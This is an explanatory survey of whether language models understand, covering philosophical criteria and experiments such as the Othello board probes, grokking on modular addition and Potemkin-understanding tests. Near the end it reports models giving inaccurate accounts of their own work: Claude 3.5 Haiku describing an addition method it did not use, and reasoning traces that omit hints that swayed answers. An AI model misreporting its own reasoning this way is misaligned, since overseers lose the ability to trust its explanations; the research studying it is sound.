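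A single scale for understanding may be too simple. *Explicating objectual understanding* proposes three: how well someone can use a theory, how well the theory fits the facts, and how justified the person is in being committed to it. Someone can do well on one scale and poorly on another. A student of medieval astronomy, for example, might skillfully use the false theory that the Sun goes round the Earth. The proposal also requires people to be committed to a theory in order to understand anything through it. That condition is harder for a language model to meet than it sounds, because a chatbot will explain a theory it has just rejected if a user asks.

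In *Degrees of language understanding*, Anastassova suggests comparing language models with children of four or five rather than with adults. Children of that age participate fully in conversations, although their understanding of language is still incomplete. If we say that these children understand language to some degree, a model's failure to match an adult doesn't by itself show that the model understands nothing. But models may fail at quite different things from children, so it may be wrong to place them low on the same scale.

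### A framework for questions about machines

Chen and colleagues, who come from psychology, philosophy and computer science, offer a procedure for turning a vague claim about machine understanding into one that people can check, without defending one theory of understanding. Every such claim has the form "S understands T", where S is a system and T is a target, so the procedure starts by specifying both.

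The term "base system" refers to large language models in general. A trained system is a particular model with fixed weights, such as DeepSeek-V3, and it becomes an embedded system when it can use a search engine or a calculator. A model and the person prompting it can also form a distributed system, which might understand a geometry problem even if neither of them does alone. People often use evidence about one of these systems to draw conclusions about another. A test of one small model is weak evidence about language models as a class, and a chatbot's good answers with a search engine may be weak evidence about the model without one. Some commercial products make it harder to tell which system the evidence is about, because they pass each question to one of several models without telling the user.

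A claim that a system understands language also needs to specify what "language" refers to. It could be the meanings of words, the grammar of English or what a speaker is hinting at, and a system might understand one of these and not the others.

Chen and colleagues divide accounts of understanding into two families. Model-based accounts define understanding by what a system has inside it, such as the right representations or algorithms. Many researchers look for a "world model", an internal structure that mirrors the things in some domain and their relations, and that guides what the system does. Ability-based accounts define understanding by what a system can do. One example is Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that understanding a word is being able to use it properly. Alan Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging typed messages, would also belong here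 if we used it to define understanding.

Either account can include further requirements, such as one about causal history. Suppose a program labels certain pictures "class 949". Its behaviour and inner workings might not determine what the label stands for, but its history does, because the people who labelled its training pictures were looking at strawberries. Chen and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex. A second Alex, whom it has never met, is so similar that treating her would have left the program in exactly the same state. If we think the program understands only the first Alex, we are counting its history as part of its understanding. Theories in which words inherit their reference, or in which training gives internal states a function, also rely on history.

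The other possible requirement is subjective experience. Once someone has chosen an account of understanding and any additional requirements, they can check whether their evidence is of the right kind, narrow the claim if the evidence doesn't fully support it, and then decide whether the model understands.

### The look-up table and the formula

Chen and colleagues compare the accounts using two imaginary systems that predict how far an object will fall in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP has a table of observed distances for one second, two seconds and so on. EQUATION calculates the distance from

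$$d=\tfrac{1}{2}\,g\,t^2$$

where d is the distance, t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. The formula gives 19.6 metres for two seconds and 44.1 metres for three. On one assessment, LOOK-UP answers 83% of the questions correctly and EQUATION only 76%. The formula can do worse on times that are in the table because it ignores air resistance, which affects real falling objects.

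Two imaginary scientists agree on all these facts. Dr Benchmark thinks performance on the assessment is at least part of understanding, and concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects more deeply. Dr Decode thinks performance is only indirect evidence of understanding, and that EQUATION understands more because its workings capture something about how the distances come about.

A model-based account supports Dr Decode. EQUATION explicitly represents how distance depends on time, including the fact that doubling the time quadruples the distance. A physicist could work out this relationship from LOOK-UP's entries, but nothing in LOOK-UP represents it. The account would still support Dr Decode if both systems had scored 80%.

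Whether an ability-based account favours LOOK-UP or EQUATION depends on which abilities count. It favours LOOK-UP if only the score on this assessment counts. But people who test AI systems usually want to know how the systems handle unfamiliar cases. When asked about 2.5 seconds, EQUATION gives 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP has no entry and can't answer. An ability-based account that requires a system to generalize can therefore also favour EQUATION, without looking inside either system.

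A small improvement to LOOK-UP would make this harder. Suppose its entries matched the formula and it filled gaps by averaging the entries on either side. It would then give 31.9 metres for 2.5 seconds, which is only 4% too high, so an assessment that allowed errors of 5% wouldn't distinguish the two systems. But if LOOK-UP had no entries beyond three seconds and extended the straight line between its last two, it would give 117.6 metres for six seconds, while the formula gives 176.4. An ability-based verdict can therefore depend heavily on how far the test cases are from the familiar ones.

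A requirement about history complicates the comparison. If LOOK-UP's entries came from real measurements, it has a direct connection to particular objects falling through air. That might justify saying it understands something narrow, but hardly gravity. Chen and colleagues don't specify where EQUATION came from, but they think its structure and abilities are good evidence that real measurements shaped it somehow, and that it might qualify as understanding gravity more broadly. People who disagree about the systems may just be imagining different histories for them.

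Requiring experience for understanding doesn't distinguish LOOK-UP from EQUATION, as there is no reason to suppose that either feels anything. Chen and colleagues see a loose parallel with the Chinese Room, where the man following rules is rather like LOOK-UP and a Chinese speaker is more like EQUATION. But the man and the speaker would have different experiences, which may be partly why people say that only the speaker understands.

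The accuracy requirement may favor LOOK-UP over EQUATION, though the example wasn't designed to show this. EQUATION ignores air resistance, so it is strictly false of the objects in the assessment, while every entry in LOOK-UP may be true. Anyone who prefers EQUATION must accept either that a system can understand something through an idealization or that it understands only objects falling in a vacuum.

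What-if questions favour EQUATION over the table, but less clearly than one might expect. EQUATION accepts only a time, so it can't calculate how far an object would fall on the Moon unless someone lowers g to 1.6, which gives 3.2 metres for two seconds. To adapt the table, that person would need new measurements or prior knowledge of the law. But if a person has to change g, some of the understanding belongs to them and not to EQUATION.

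The example leaves one problem for ability-based accounts unsolved. LOOK-UP fails on new cases only because its table has gaps, but Ned Block's imaginary conversation machine has a stored reply for every point in any hour-long conversation. An ability-based account could count the machine's failure after an hour against it, but a longer list would fix that too. Eventually it is hard to avoid saying that the machine lacks understanding because of how it works.

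### What constitutes understanding and what is evidence for it

Chen and colleagues think that many arguments about machine understanding go wrong because people don't say whether they take a test result to be evidence of understanding, as a high temperature is evidence of an infection, or the understanding itself. Two researchers who disagree about what the scores mean could run many more tests and still disagree.

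Most people treat a law student's good score on the American bar exam as evidence of relevant knowledge, some experience and the ability to apply the law to new cases, rather than as legal understanding in itself. The score is fairly good evidence for humans because people who pass usually have these things as well. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored in the top 10% on the exam. The model had no experience of legal practice, and it might not have had the general ability that the exam measures in students. Its score was real, but inferring understanding from it required a separate argument.

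Even on an ability-based account, a test score is usually only evidence of the ability. A researcher who gives a model 500 reasoning problems wants to know whether it can reason beyond those problems. The model may do well because developers have optimized it for that kind of test, or because it has seen very similar questions. It may also do badly for reasons unrelated to the ability, as a good mathematician might fail an exam in a language they read poorly. Psychologists call the underlying capacity competence and distinguish it from performance on a particular test.

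Evidence from inside a system can also mislead, as it did with the early truth probes. Even having the right internal structure may not be enough for understanding. Chen and colleagues imagine researchers finding Newton's law of gravitation encoded in the brain of someone who keeps misapplying it. We would be reluctant to say that this person understood the law. A sensible model-based account therefore requires the structure to affect what the system does, which brings it closer to an ability-based account. The two may be closer still in practice, because anyone designing a test of generalization has to decide which features of a problem matter, and that decision is already a view about how a system should represent the problem.

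One could also ask the system whether it understands. Defays (2026) reports in *Forms of Understanding in Artificial Intelligence* that ChatGPT, when asked in February 2026 whether it understood the text it generated, answered "No" and added that it predicted patterns. This is very weak evidence, because developers train chatbots in how to talk about themselves. People aren't reliable judges of their own understanding either. Grimm argues that understanding isn't transparent, so people can think they understand something when they don't.

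### Three tiers of internal structure

If understanding depends on internal structure, Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the most detailed account of which structures to look for. They start from the usual idea that understanding consists in grasping connections, and distinguish three kinds of connection that a language model could contain. Each corresponds to a kind of understanding, and each kind builds on the one before.

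**Conceptual understanding** connects the different ways one thing can appear. "San Francisco's most famous landmark" and "the orange bridge in SF" share few words, but they describe the same bridge. Beckmann and Queloz associate this tier with features. If we treat a model's activations at a given point as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions, a feature is a direction in that space, and the distance along it shows how strongly the model represents a particular thing. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge should respond to the bridge under very different descriptions. It should respond most strongly to that bridge, not to bridges or landmarks in general, and changing it should change what the model writes.

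In their second tier, **state-of-the-world understanding**, a model connects features in ways that reflect how things happen to be. You can have the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge without knowing who designed it or when it opened. A model can store such facts in weights that link one feature to another, so that activating "Golden Gate Bridge" also activates "in San Francisco". Beckmann and Queloz call this the static form. In the dynamic form, the model updates an internal picture as a situation changes, for example by tracking the pieces on a board during a game.

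**Principled understanding** connects facts through a rule that generates them. In a model, a circuit carries out this rule as a general procedure. For example, nine hours after five o'clock is two o'clock. A model could memorize every such sum, or it could have a circuit that adds the numbers and wraps around at 12. The circuit would also give the right answer to sums the model had never seen. Models also have a simple circuit that completes repeated sequences, so that after "Michael Jordan" has appeared once in a text, a second "Michael" leads to "Jordan". This procedure is general enough to work for any names, but Beckmann and Queloz don't count it as principled understanding because it doesn't unify any facts.

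They also distinguish "crystallized" from "fluid" understanding. A circuit formed in training gives the model crystallized understanding of a principle. Fluid understanding would mean discovering a new principle after training, while working on an unfamiliar problem. A model could have a great deal of crystallized understanding but little fluid understanding.

The top tier fits the philosophical theories well. A circuit for clock arithmetic is more compact than a list of sums and handles new cases, as Wilkenfeld and Hills would want, and the rule it follows is true. The middle tier is less convincing as a form of understanding. A link between "Michael Jordan" and "basketball" is the kind of isolated fact that philosophers contrast with understanding, and a pupil who had memorized a thousand of them might still understand very little. The dynamic form is more convincing, because each part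 of an internal board has to fit with the rest.

Accuracy is also a problem. Beckmann and Queloz connect state-of-the-world understanding with the idea that understanding must be factive, but a weight that linked the Golden Gate Bridge to Los Angeles would be the same kind of structure as one that linked it to San Francisco. Looking inside the model can therefore show that it has connected two things, but we have to compare the connection with the world to tell whether it is correct.

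Finding one of these structures also doesn't show that the model used it for a particular answer. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of good circuits, memorized text and crude shortcuts, in which the text and shortcuts sometimes determine the output instead of the good circuits. Their criteria are therefore best applied to one task at a time. People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think people are distinctive in being able to override them and look for simpler, more unified explanations.

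### Whether understanding requires consciousness

A system could satisfy every criterion discussed so far without having any experiences, and some people think such a system would understand nothing. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued, from the ordinary use of the words, that intelligence requires understanding and that understanding requires some awareness. John Searle later described the conclusion of his Chinese Room argument in similar terms.

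Ordinary usage is weak evidence about whether understanding requires consciousness. Until recently, everything that could hold a conversation was conscious, so people didn't need to distinguish the two when they used the word "understand". Better arguments come from cases where an experience seems to add something. Most people can learn that the Sun is about 1.3 million times the size of the Earth, but seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn gives them a grasp of the difference that the number didn't. Chen and colleagues report that some philosophers think conscious imagining of this sort is essential to understanding. They also quote an example from the philosopher Stephen Turner, in which a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The daughter knows how to use the word but, according to her mother, lacks the experience.

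Philosophers of science have good reasons to distrust the feeling of understanding. Carl Hempel observed that a bad explanation can satisfy people completely, and conspiracy theories often do. Henk de Regt argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for real understanding. This rules out the view that understanding is an "aha!" experience, but it doesn't show that a being with no experiences could understand something.

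In *Understanding without Consciousness*, Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi argue that understanding does not require consciousness. They distinguish the structure of meanings from conscious access to it, using the mathematical idea of a group as an example. The definition of a group implied many facts about groups, including some that nobody had yet thought of, so its meaning went beyond anyone's experience of it. In their view, language models can work with such structures without being conscious of them.

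The example shows that meaning can exist without anyone being conscious of it, but it does not show that understanding can. Before anyone thought of those facts about groups, nobody understood them either. To show that understanding can be unconscious, Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi need to explain what it is for a system to work with meanings. Their explanation relies on quantum cognition, a research programme that uses the mathematics of quantum theory to model how people combine concepts. Quantum cognition is a contentious basis for this explanation, and the case against requiring consciousness is stronger without it.

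A chemist who is asleep, or thinking about lunch, still understands chemistry. Understanding therefore looks more like a lasting ability to explain, predict and infer than an episode of conscious thought. Someone who thinks consciousness is necessary can reply that the chemist could consciously think about chemistry, while a machine never could. They would then need to explain what conscious thought would add if the machine could already give the same explanations for the same reasons.

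Understanding what grief is like plausibly requires having felt grief or something close to it, and skill at predicting how bereaved people behave would not replace that. It is much harder to see what experience would add to an understanding of falling objects, contract law or clock arithmetic. Chen and colleagues suggest that, even for love, experience might be the only way to acquire the right internal representation, but the understanding would consist in the representation itself. If that is right, consciousness would matter as a cause of understanding, and a machine that acquired the representation some other way would have the same understanding.

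David Chalmers, as Defays reports, distinguishes three kinds of understanding. You have explanatory understanding of something if you can explain it, use-based understanding if you can use it appropriately, and phenomenal understanding if you have the experience of understanding it. A machine without consciousness would lack the third kind by definition, but it might still have the other two. One could consistently hold that the first two kinds never count as understanding without the third, but there is no way to test this view on a machine because there is no agreed way to measure a machine's consciousness.

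### The criteria compared

The criteria below can be combined. Wilkenfeld's account, for example, requires both a compact representation and the ability to use it. The requirements about history and experience supplement other accounts.

| Criterion | What it requires | Test that bears on it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What-if questions | Saying how a change in one thing would affect others | Questions about altered situations that are unlikely to be in the training text | A system may have memorized similar answers |
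| Explanation and inference | Explaining something and reasoning about similar cases | New cases that need the same explanation | Fluent explanations are easy to imitate |
| Compression | A compact representation from which the system can recover many facts | Whether a small mechanism gives correct answers without stored examples | File compression is compact too, so the account also has to require the right uses |
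| Accuracy | Representations that are true, at least on central points | Comparing answers and internal links with the facts | Useful scientific theories contain deliberate falsehoods |
| Conceptual structure | A feature that unites different descriptions of one thing | Finding the feature, checking what else activates it, and changing it | The feature may track something that usually accompanies the thing |
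| State-of-the-world structure | Links between features, or an internal picture that the system updates | Changing a link or the picture and seeing whether answers change to match | Separate links may be no more than stored facts, and can be false |
| Principled structure | A circuit that applies a general rule | Disabling the circuit, and testing cases outside the training data | The system may also use shortcuts that override the circuit |
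| Range of abilities | Success across a suitable range of cases | Varied and unfamiliar tasks | A large enough look-up table could pass |
| Causal history | The right connection between the system and what it understands | Tracing the training data and feedback | Two systems with identical workings and behaviour could differ in understanding |
| Conscious experience | Some relevant subjective experience | No agreed test for machines | It is unclear what experience adds for subjects such as arithmetic or law |

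## How models fare against the criteria

Researchers have tested models against most of these criteria, but they have rarely tested the same model against more than one or two. The clearest evidence about internal structure comes from small networks built for a single task, while most evidence about abilities comes from commercial chatbots, whose internals outsiders usually can't inspect.

### The board inside an Othello model

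Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so a list of the moves doesn't show at a glance who holds which square.

In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves. It learned to produce legal moves almost every time without ever seeing a board or the rules. It did so even in games that began with an opening the researchers had kept out of the training data, so it wasn't just replaying memorized games. Beckmann and Queloz use the experiment as their main example of a model that updates an internal picture as a situation changes.

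Li's team trained probes to read from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only multiply the activations by fixed weights and add them up, did badly. Probes that were themselves small neural networks had error rates as low as 1.7%, but as van Duijn and colleagues point out, a probe that complex might have computed the board state itself. Neel Nanda and colleagues removed much of this doubt by training linear probes to read squares as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black or white. These probes were almost perfect.

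Both teams also changed the activations to represent a different board, for example by flipping one disc. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. This is strong evidence that the model used its representation of the board to choose moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the work with seven language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. All of them learned similar features of the board, with accuracy of up to 99%.

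The original model seemed to rely less on the board in the last few moves of a game, and Nanda's team suspected that it had switched to simpler rules of thumb. Other researchers found such rules, including one that updated certain squares only when a player moved to A4 and particular neighbouring squares were occupied.

Li's team had trained two versions of the model, one on random legal games and one on games between experts. In the random version, only the squares that made a move legal had much effect on the prediction. In the expert version, distant squares mattered too, which Beckmann and Queloz take as a sign that it grasped how parts of the board depend on one another. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) describes a different test, which replaces a model's chosen move with another legal one and lets the game continue. The random version still played near-perfect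 games, but the expert version failed immediately. Its sensitivity to the whole board may have come from habits that worked only in the positions experts usually reach.

### From memorized sums to a general method

Nanda and colleagues also trained a very small network on modular addition, which is clock arithmetic with a different number of hours. They used 113 hours, so 55 + 71 = 126 wraps around to 13. There are 12,769 possible sums, and they trained the network on only some of them.

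At first it memorized. Its accuracy soon reached 100% on the sums in the training data but stayed low on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on sums it had never seen rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". By examining the weights and disabling parts of the network, Nanda's team worked out the method it had learned:

1. The network turns each number into an angle, so that 113 steps make a full circle. It stores the angle as a cosine and a sine.
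2. It adds the two angles by multiplying and adding their cosines and sines, as in the school formula

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)=\cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b-\sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b,\qquad \theta_a=\frac{2\pi k a}{113}$$

3. It scores every possible answer c by how close it lies to the combined angle.
4. It does this on five circles at once, each with its own value of k, and adds the scores:

$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_{k}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

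The network needs no separate step for wrapping around, because a point that goes past the top of a circle starts round again. The extra circles add precision. On a circle with k = 1, the right answer to 55 + 71 scores 1, but its neighbour 14 scores 0.998. With k = 10, 14 would score only 0.85. However, higher values of k also give high scores to some numbers that are far from the answer. With k = 2, for example, 69 scores 0.998. But 69 scores almost −1 when k = 1, so its total is lower than the right answer's once the network adds the scores together.

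The network stopped relying on memorization because training penalized large weights, and storing thousands of separate sums takes more weight than one general method. At various points in training, Nanda's team disabled the circuit that carried out the general method to test how well memorization worked alone, then disabled everything else to test the circuit. The circuit had formed before accuracy jumped, and the jump came as training removed the memorized sums.

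A network trained to add on a clock with 113 hours is the best single piece of evidence that a network can move from something like Chen and colleagues' LOOK-UP to something like their EQUATION. Its method is compact and mathematically correct, and it handles new cases. It does less well on what-if questions because the number 113 is built into the weights. For example, the network can't compute 55 + 71 on a clock with 100 hours.

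### Similar structures in large models

In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model. The feature responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions in several languages, and it also meets Beckmann and Queloz's other tests for conceptual structure. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. In 2025 other researchers described a feature for eyes that responded to words for them, to the colon in a text smiley and to computer code for drawing them.

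Researchers have found more elaborate structures in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To determine when to start a new line, the model represents the number of characters in the current line and compares it with the usual line length by rotating one representation relative to the other. This resembles the circles in the modular addition network, although nobody trained Claude specifically to count characters. Van Duijn and colleagues also report some evidence of planning. The model represented a goal ahead of time and used it to shape the words leading up to it.

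These findings strongly suggest that such structures also occur outside toy networks. But researchers chose the cases partly because they could trace them, so the findings don't show how much of a large model's behaviour works this way.

### Accurate routes on an impossible map

A network can also predict well with a badly wrong picture of its subject. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained one on directions through Manhattan and asked it for routes between pairs of points. According to Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, its directions were accurate 99% of the time. But the street map the researchers pieced together from its routes contained invented roads, roads that jumped across Central Park and diagonal streets through the grid.

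The researchers also tested whether the network was coherent. If two journeys have reached the same corner and share a destination, the same routes should be open to both. A network trained on random journeys scored 100% on this test when the researchers looked only at the next turn, but 50% when they included longer continuations.

The map is a reconstruction, and a network might produce good directions without using anything like a map. Such a network would still fail on a model-based account that requires a map. On an ability-based account, the verdict depends on which journeys count, because a driver who knows only fixed routes does well until a road is closed.

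Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked a similar question about planets. Johannes Kepler could predict orbits accurately from the fact that they are ellipses. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance r between two masses:

$$F=\frac{G\,m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

The researchers trained a network on simulated orbits until it could predict the paths of planets in solar systems that were not in its training data. They then trained it a little further on some of the forces and had it predict the rest, which it did poorly. When they used a program to search for a formula that fit these predictions, it returned a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each sample of solar systems.

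Their general method, the "inductive bias probe", tests what a network falls back on when it has few examples. In a game, the researchers give each board position a random label of zero or one, train the network on a few of these labels and see how it labels the rest. They repeat this many times. If the network thinks in terms of board positions, two move lists x and x′ that lead to the same position should get the same label:

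$$\Pr\bigl(\hat m(x)=\hat m(x')\,\big|\,\phi(x)=\phi(x')\bigr)$$

Here m̂ is the label the network predicts and φ gives the board position. This probability should be high, and the matching probability for lists that lead to different positions should be lower. On Othello, networks tended to group positions by which moves were legal next rather than by where the discs were. This doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, because a network can use the board to work out the legal moves and still carry over only the legal moves when it learns something new. But the result weakens the idea that finding a board inside a network shows that the network understands the game in general.

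Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure with orbits to how the earlier team had presented the data. That team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The tokens didn't show which bins were neighbours, and the network never fully learned which positions were close together, so it couldn't find a law that depends on distance. When Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training, a similar network learned to fit ellipses. When they also limited how many earlier positions it could use, it began to represent forces. Newton's laws need only the last two positions to give the next one, whereas fitting an ellipse takes a longer stretch of the orbit.

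Training on prediction can lead a network to a correct law, but whether it does depends on small design choices. Liu and colleagues made those choices knowing which law they hoped the network would find. Their successful model that fit ellipses to the orbits shows why accuracy is a poor guide to understanding. It had a compact and true description of the orbits, but no representation of why planets follow them.

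None of these networks was trained on text. A chatbot can state Newton's law perfectly, so the more useful test for chatbots is whether they can apply what they state.

### Defining a concept and applying it

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. It then failed to complete a poem in that scheme, though when asked whether its own words rhymed, it correctly answered that they didn't. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) named this kind of failure after the fake villages that Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress visitors.

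Mancoridis and colleagues base their argument on how exams work. There are endless possible ways to misunderstand haiku, but people do so in only a few. Someone who thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in the definition and in every poem. A few well-chosen questions, which they call a "keystone", can therefore show that a person has understood. The same questions work for a language model only if models misunderstand concepts in the ways people do. Otherwise, a model could pass the keystone and still misapply the concept, so passing wouldn't show that it understands, as it would for a student.

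Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples, produce an example that met certain conditions, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. The models failed 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They misclassified about 28% of the examples, which the paper reports as 55% because it doubles classification errors so that random guessing would have a failure rate of 100%. DeepSeek-V3, the model that gave false birthdays for Adam Kalai, was close to average on all three tasks.

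The researchers also had each model produce an example of a concept and then asked it, in a separate conversation, whether the example was a good one. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out reasoning before it answers, did so under 2% of the time. In a broader test, models wrote and answered their own questions, then graded the answers. They disagreed with themselves in about 31% of cases, and reasoning models did no better. A disagreement means that either the answer or the grade was wrong, but it could come from a slip as easily as from a misunderstanding.

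A blog post, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, objects that students often memorize definitions they can't apply, that the researchers never gave the same tasks to people, and that doubling the errors makes the results look worse. The post overcorrects by halving all three columns, since the researchers had doubled only the classification figures. But the missing comparison with people is a serious gap, because the researchers' argument assumes that people who can define a concept can also use it, and teachers have good reason to doubt that.

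Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer this by using a stricter keystone. They looked only at concepts that a model had defined correctly and applied correctly several times, and found that the models did only slightly better on further questions. Some of the production tasks may also have been hard for reasons unrelated to the concept. A model that processes tokens has no direct access to sounds, so it might know what a rhyme scheme is and still write bad rhymes. That explanation doesn't apply to the sunk cost fallacy. The study gives good evidence that a correct definition from these models was a weak sign of understanding, though we can't tell from it how much weaker than a definition from a person.

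### Newer tests of the same gap

The seven models are old by now, and the closest tests of newer systems use different tasks. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, studied whether models can use what they recognize about other people's beliefs. For example, a model might be told that a shopper picks up a sealed tube of mouldy crisps, then asked whether the shopper knows about the mould and whether the shopper will pay for the crisps or complain. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered questions about what the person knew correctly 99.4% of the time but predicted behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. The model was making a consistent mistake, perhaps by predicting what someone who knew all the facts would do.

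The model's score on behaviour rose to 63.2% when the researchers reminded it of the character's state of mind. That suggests a failure of performance more than of competence, since the reminder contained nothing the model couldn't already work out. But worked examples raised the score on behaviour to 66.0% while lowering the score on judging whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%. If the examples had only helped the model use an understanding it already had, both scores should have improved.

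Larger models show a related weakness in unfamiliar physics. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro everyday descriptions of worlds with different laws. In one world, force equals mass times velocity, so an object stops as soon as nothing pushes it. The models had to work out the rules, state them precisely, predict new cases and review their own work. They passed 6 of 15 trials in that world, 6 of 15 in a world with Aristotle's physics, and none of 15 in a more complicated invented world.

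In the complicated world, the models almost always predicted correctly whether a quantity would rise or fall, but they often got the amount wrong because they reverted to the standard laws. When a trial contained an error, the model reported no error on review at least two-thirds of the time. These are demanding what-if questions, and the results suggest that the models could follow a new rule in outline but still used familiar rules in their calculations. Fifteen trials per world is a small sample, and these models are no longer the strongest.

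The most recent evidence concerns consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current models on 544 easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The table compares how often a single answer was right with the estimated chance of getting all four variants right four times each.

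| Model | Single answer right | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

A system usually has to be very accurate to get 16 answers in a row right, which partly explains the lower numbers. The researchers had also picked questions that at least one earlier model had failed. A model that failed one question usually answered its close variants correctly, whereas a model that lacked the ability altogether should have failed most of the group. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but nobody gave them the variants or asked them to repeat their answers, so we don't know how consistent they would have been.

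About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, so they provide little evidence about whether models understand language. In another 8%, the model missed a changed detail and answered a familiar version of the question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition was different. Errors like these would support Titus's view that models respond to statistics and not to meaning, because the familiar wording and the meaning favoured different answers. But they made up less than 1% of all answers, although only some of the questions contained such a change. Current models seem to follow the meaning much more often than they fall back on the familiar version.

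### Several mechanisms at once

A model may be inconsistent partly because it handles the same problem in several ways at once. Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated an answer of around 92, another computed the last digit, 5, and a third computed the last two digits, 95. Together they gave 95. The first two would almost have been enough, since 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

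In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that, when they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described a quite different method. It said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. People use this method when they explain addition in writing, and the model had probably learned it from such explanations. Its ability to add had developed separately, through training that rewarded right answers regardless of how the network reached them.

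The explanation described a correct way to add, but the model had not added that way. On Alison Hills's criterion, someone who understands something can explain it in their own words. But if a model's explanations and calculations come from different mechanisms, a good explanation isn't evidence about the calculation. Something similar is true of people with skills such as catching a ball, but a pupil who can explain carrying has usually learned to add that way.

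Models that write out their reasoning before answering are easier to inspect, but that reasoning can leave out things that influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested this by adding hints to questions and checking whether a model mentioned a hint when it had influenced the answer. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning left the hint out about a quarter of the time. An earlier study put the figure at 61%, but it used subtler hints and a stricter definition of a mention.

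Parallel mechanisms can also compete. If all apples are edible fruits and all edible fruits are fruits, it follows that all apples are fruits. A similar argument, which goes from apples to "vegetations" and from vegetations to "institutions" and concludes that some apples are institutions, is also valid. Researchers found a circuit in language models that follows the logic correctly in such cases. But other mechanisms respond to whether the sentences are plausible, and they can override this circuit, so the models, like people, accept the sensible argument more readily than the silly one.

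In 2025, Jack Merullo and colleagues separated some of these mechanisms by distinguishing weights that matter across many kinds of text from weights that matter only in special cases. When they removed the special-purpose weights, the models became worse at reciting text and at answering factual questions from memory, but mostly kept the ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a provided passage. This fits the distinction between knowing isolated facts and understanding how things are connected, and suggests that the two depend on partly different mechanisms in a language model.

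### A computer-checked proof

Kelly and colleagues contrast the failures on easy questions with computer-checked AI work on some of the hardest problems in mathematics, including the generalized Riemann hypothesis. One case short enough to examine in detail is a five-page paper, signed by Anthropic's model Claude, that solves the invariant subspace problem. Anthropic posted it on 2 December 2026. The article *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, on the site *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, reports that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

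A linear operator is a rule that moves the points of a space in a regular way, as a rotation does. When a globe spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis, so the axis is an "invariant subspace" of the rotation. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every bounded operator on a separable complex Hilbert space, a kind of infinite-dimensional space, must have a closed invariant subspace other than the whole space and a single point. The paper constructs an operator without one.

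The proof meets the demand for accuracy about as well as anything could. A proof checker confirms that every step follows from the definitions and axioms, so people only have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. But accuracy isn't enough for understanding. The checker is accurate too, yet it handles symbols by their shape, as the man in Searle's room does, and nobody thinks it understands operators.

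Finding the proof, by contrast, is very strong evidence on an ability-based account that the model understood a good deal about operators. The model can't have looked up the answer, because nobody had it, and it can't have found it by trying possibilities blindly. If five pages amount to 3,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10<sup>14,000</sup> texts of that length. The model must have had some way of telling promising ideas from hopeless ones, in a case well beyond its training examples.

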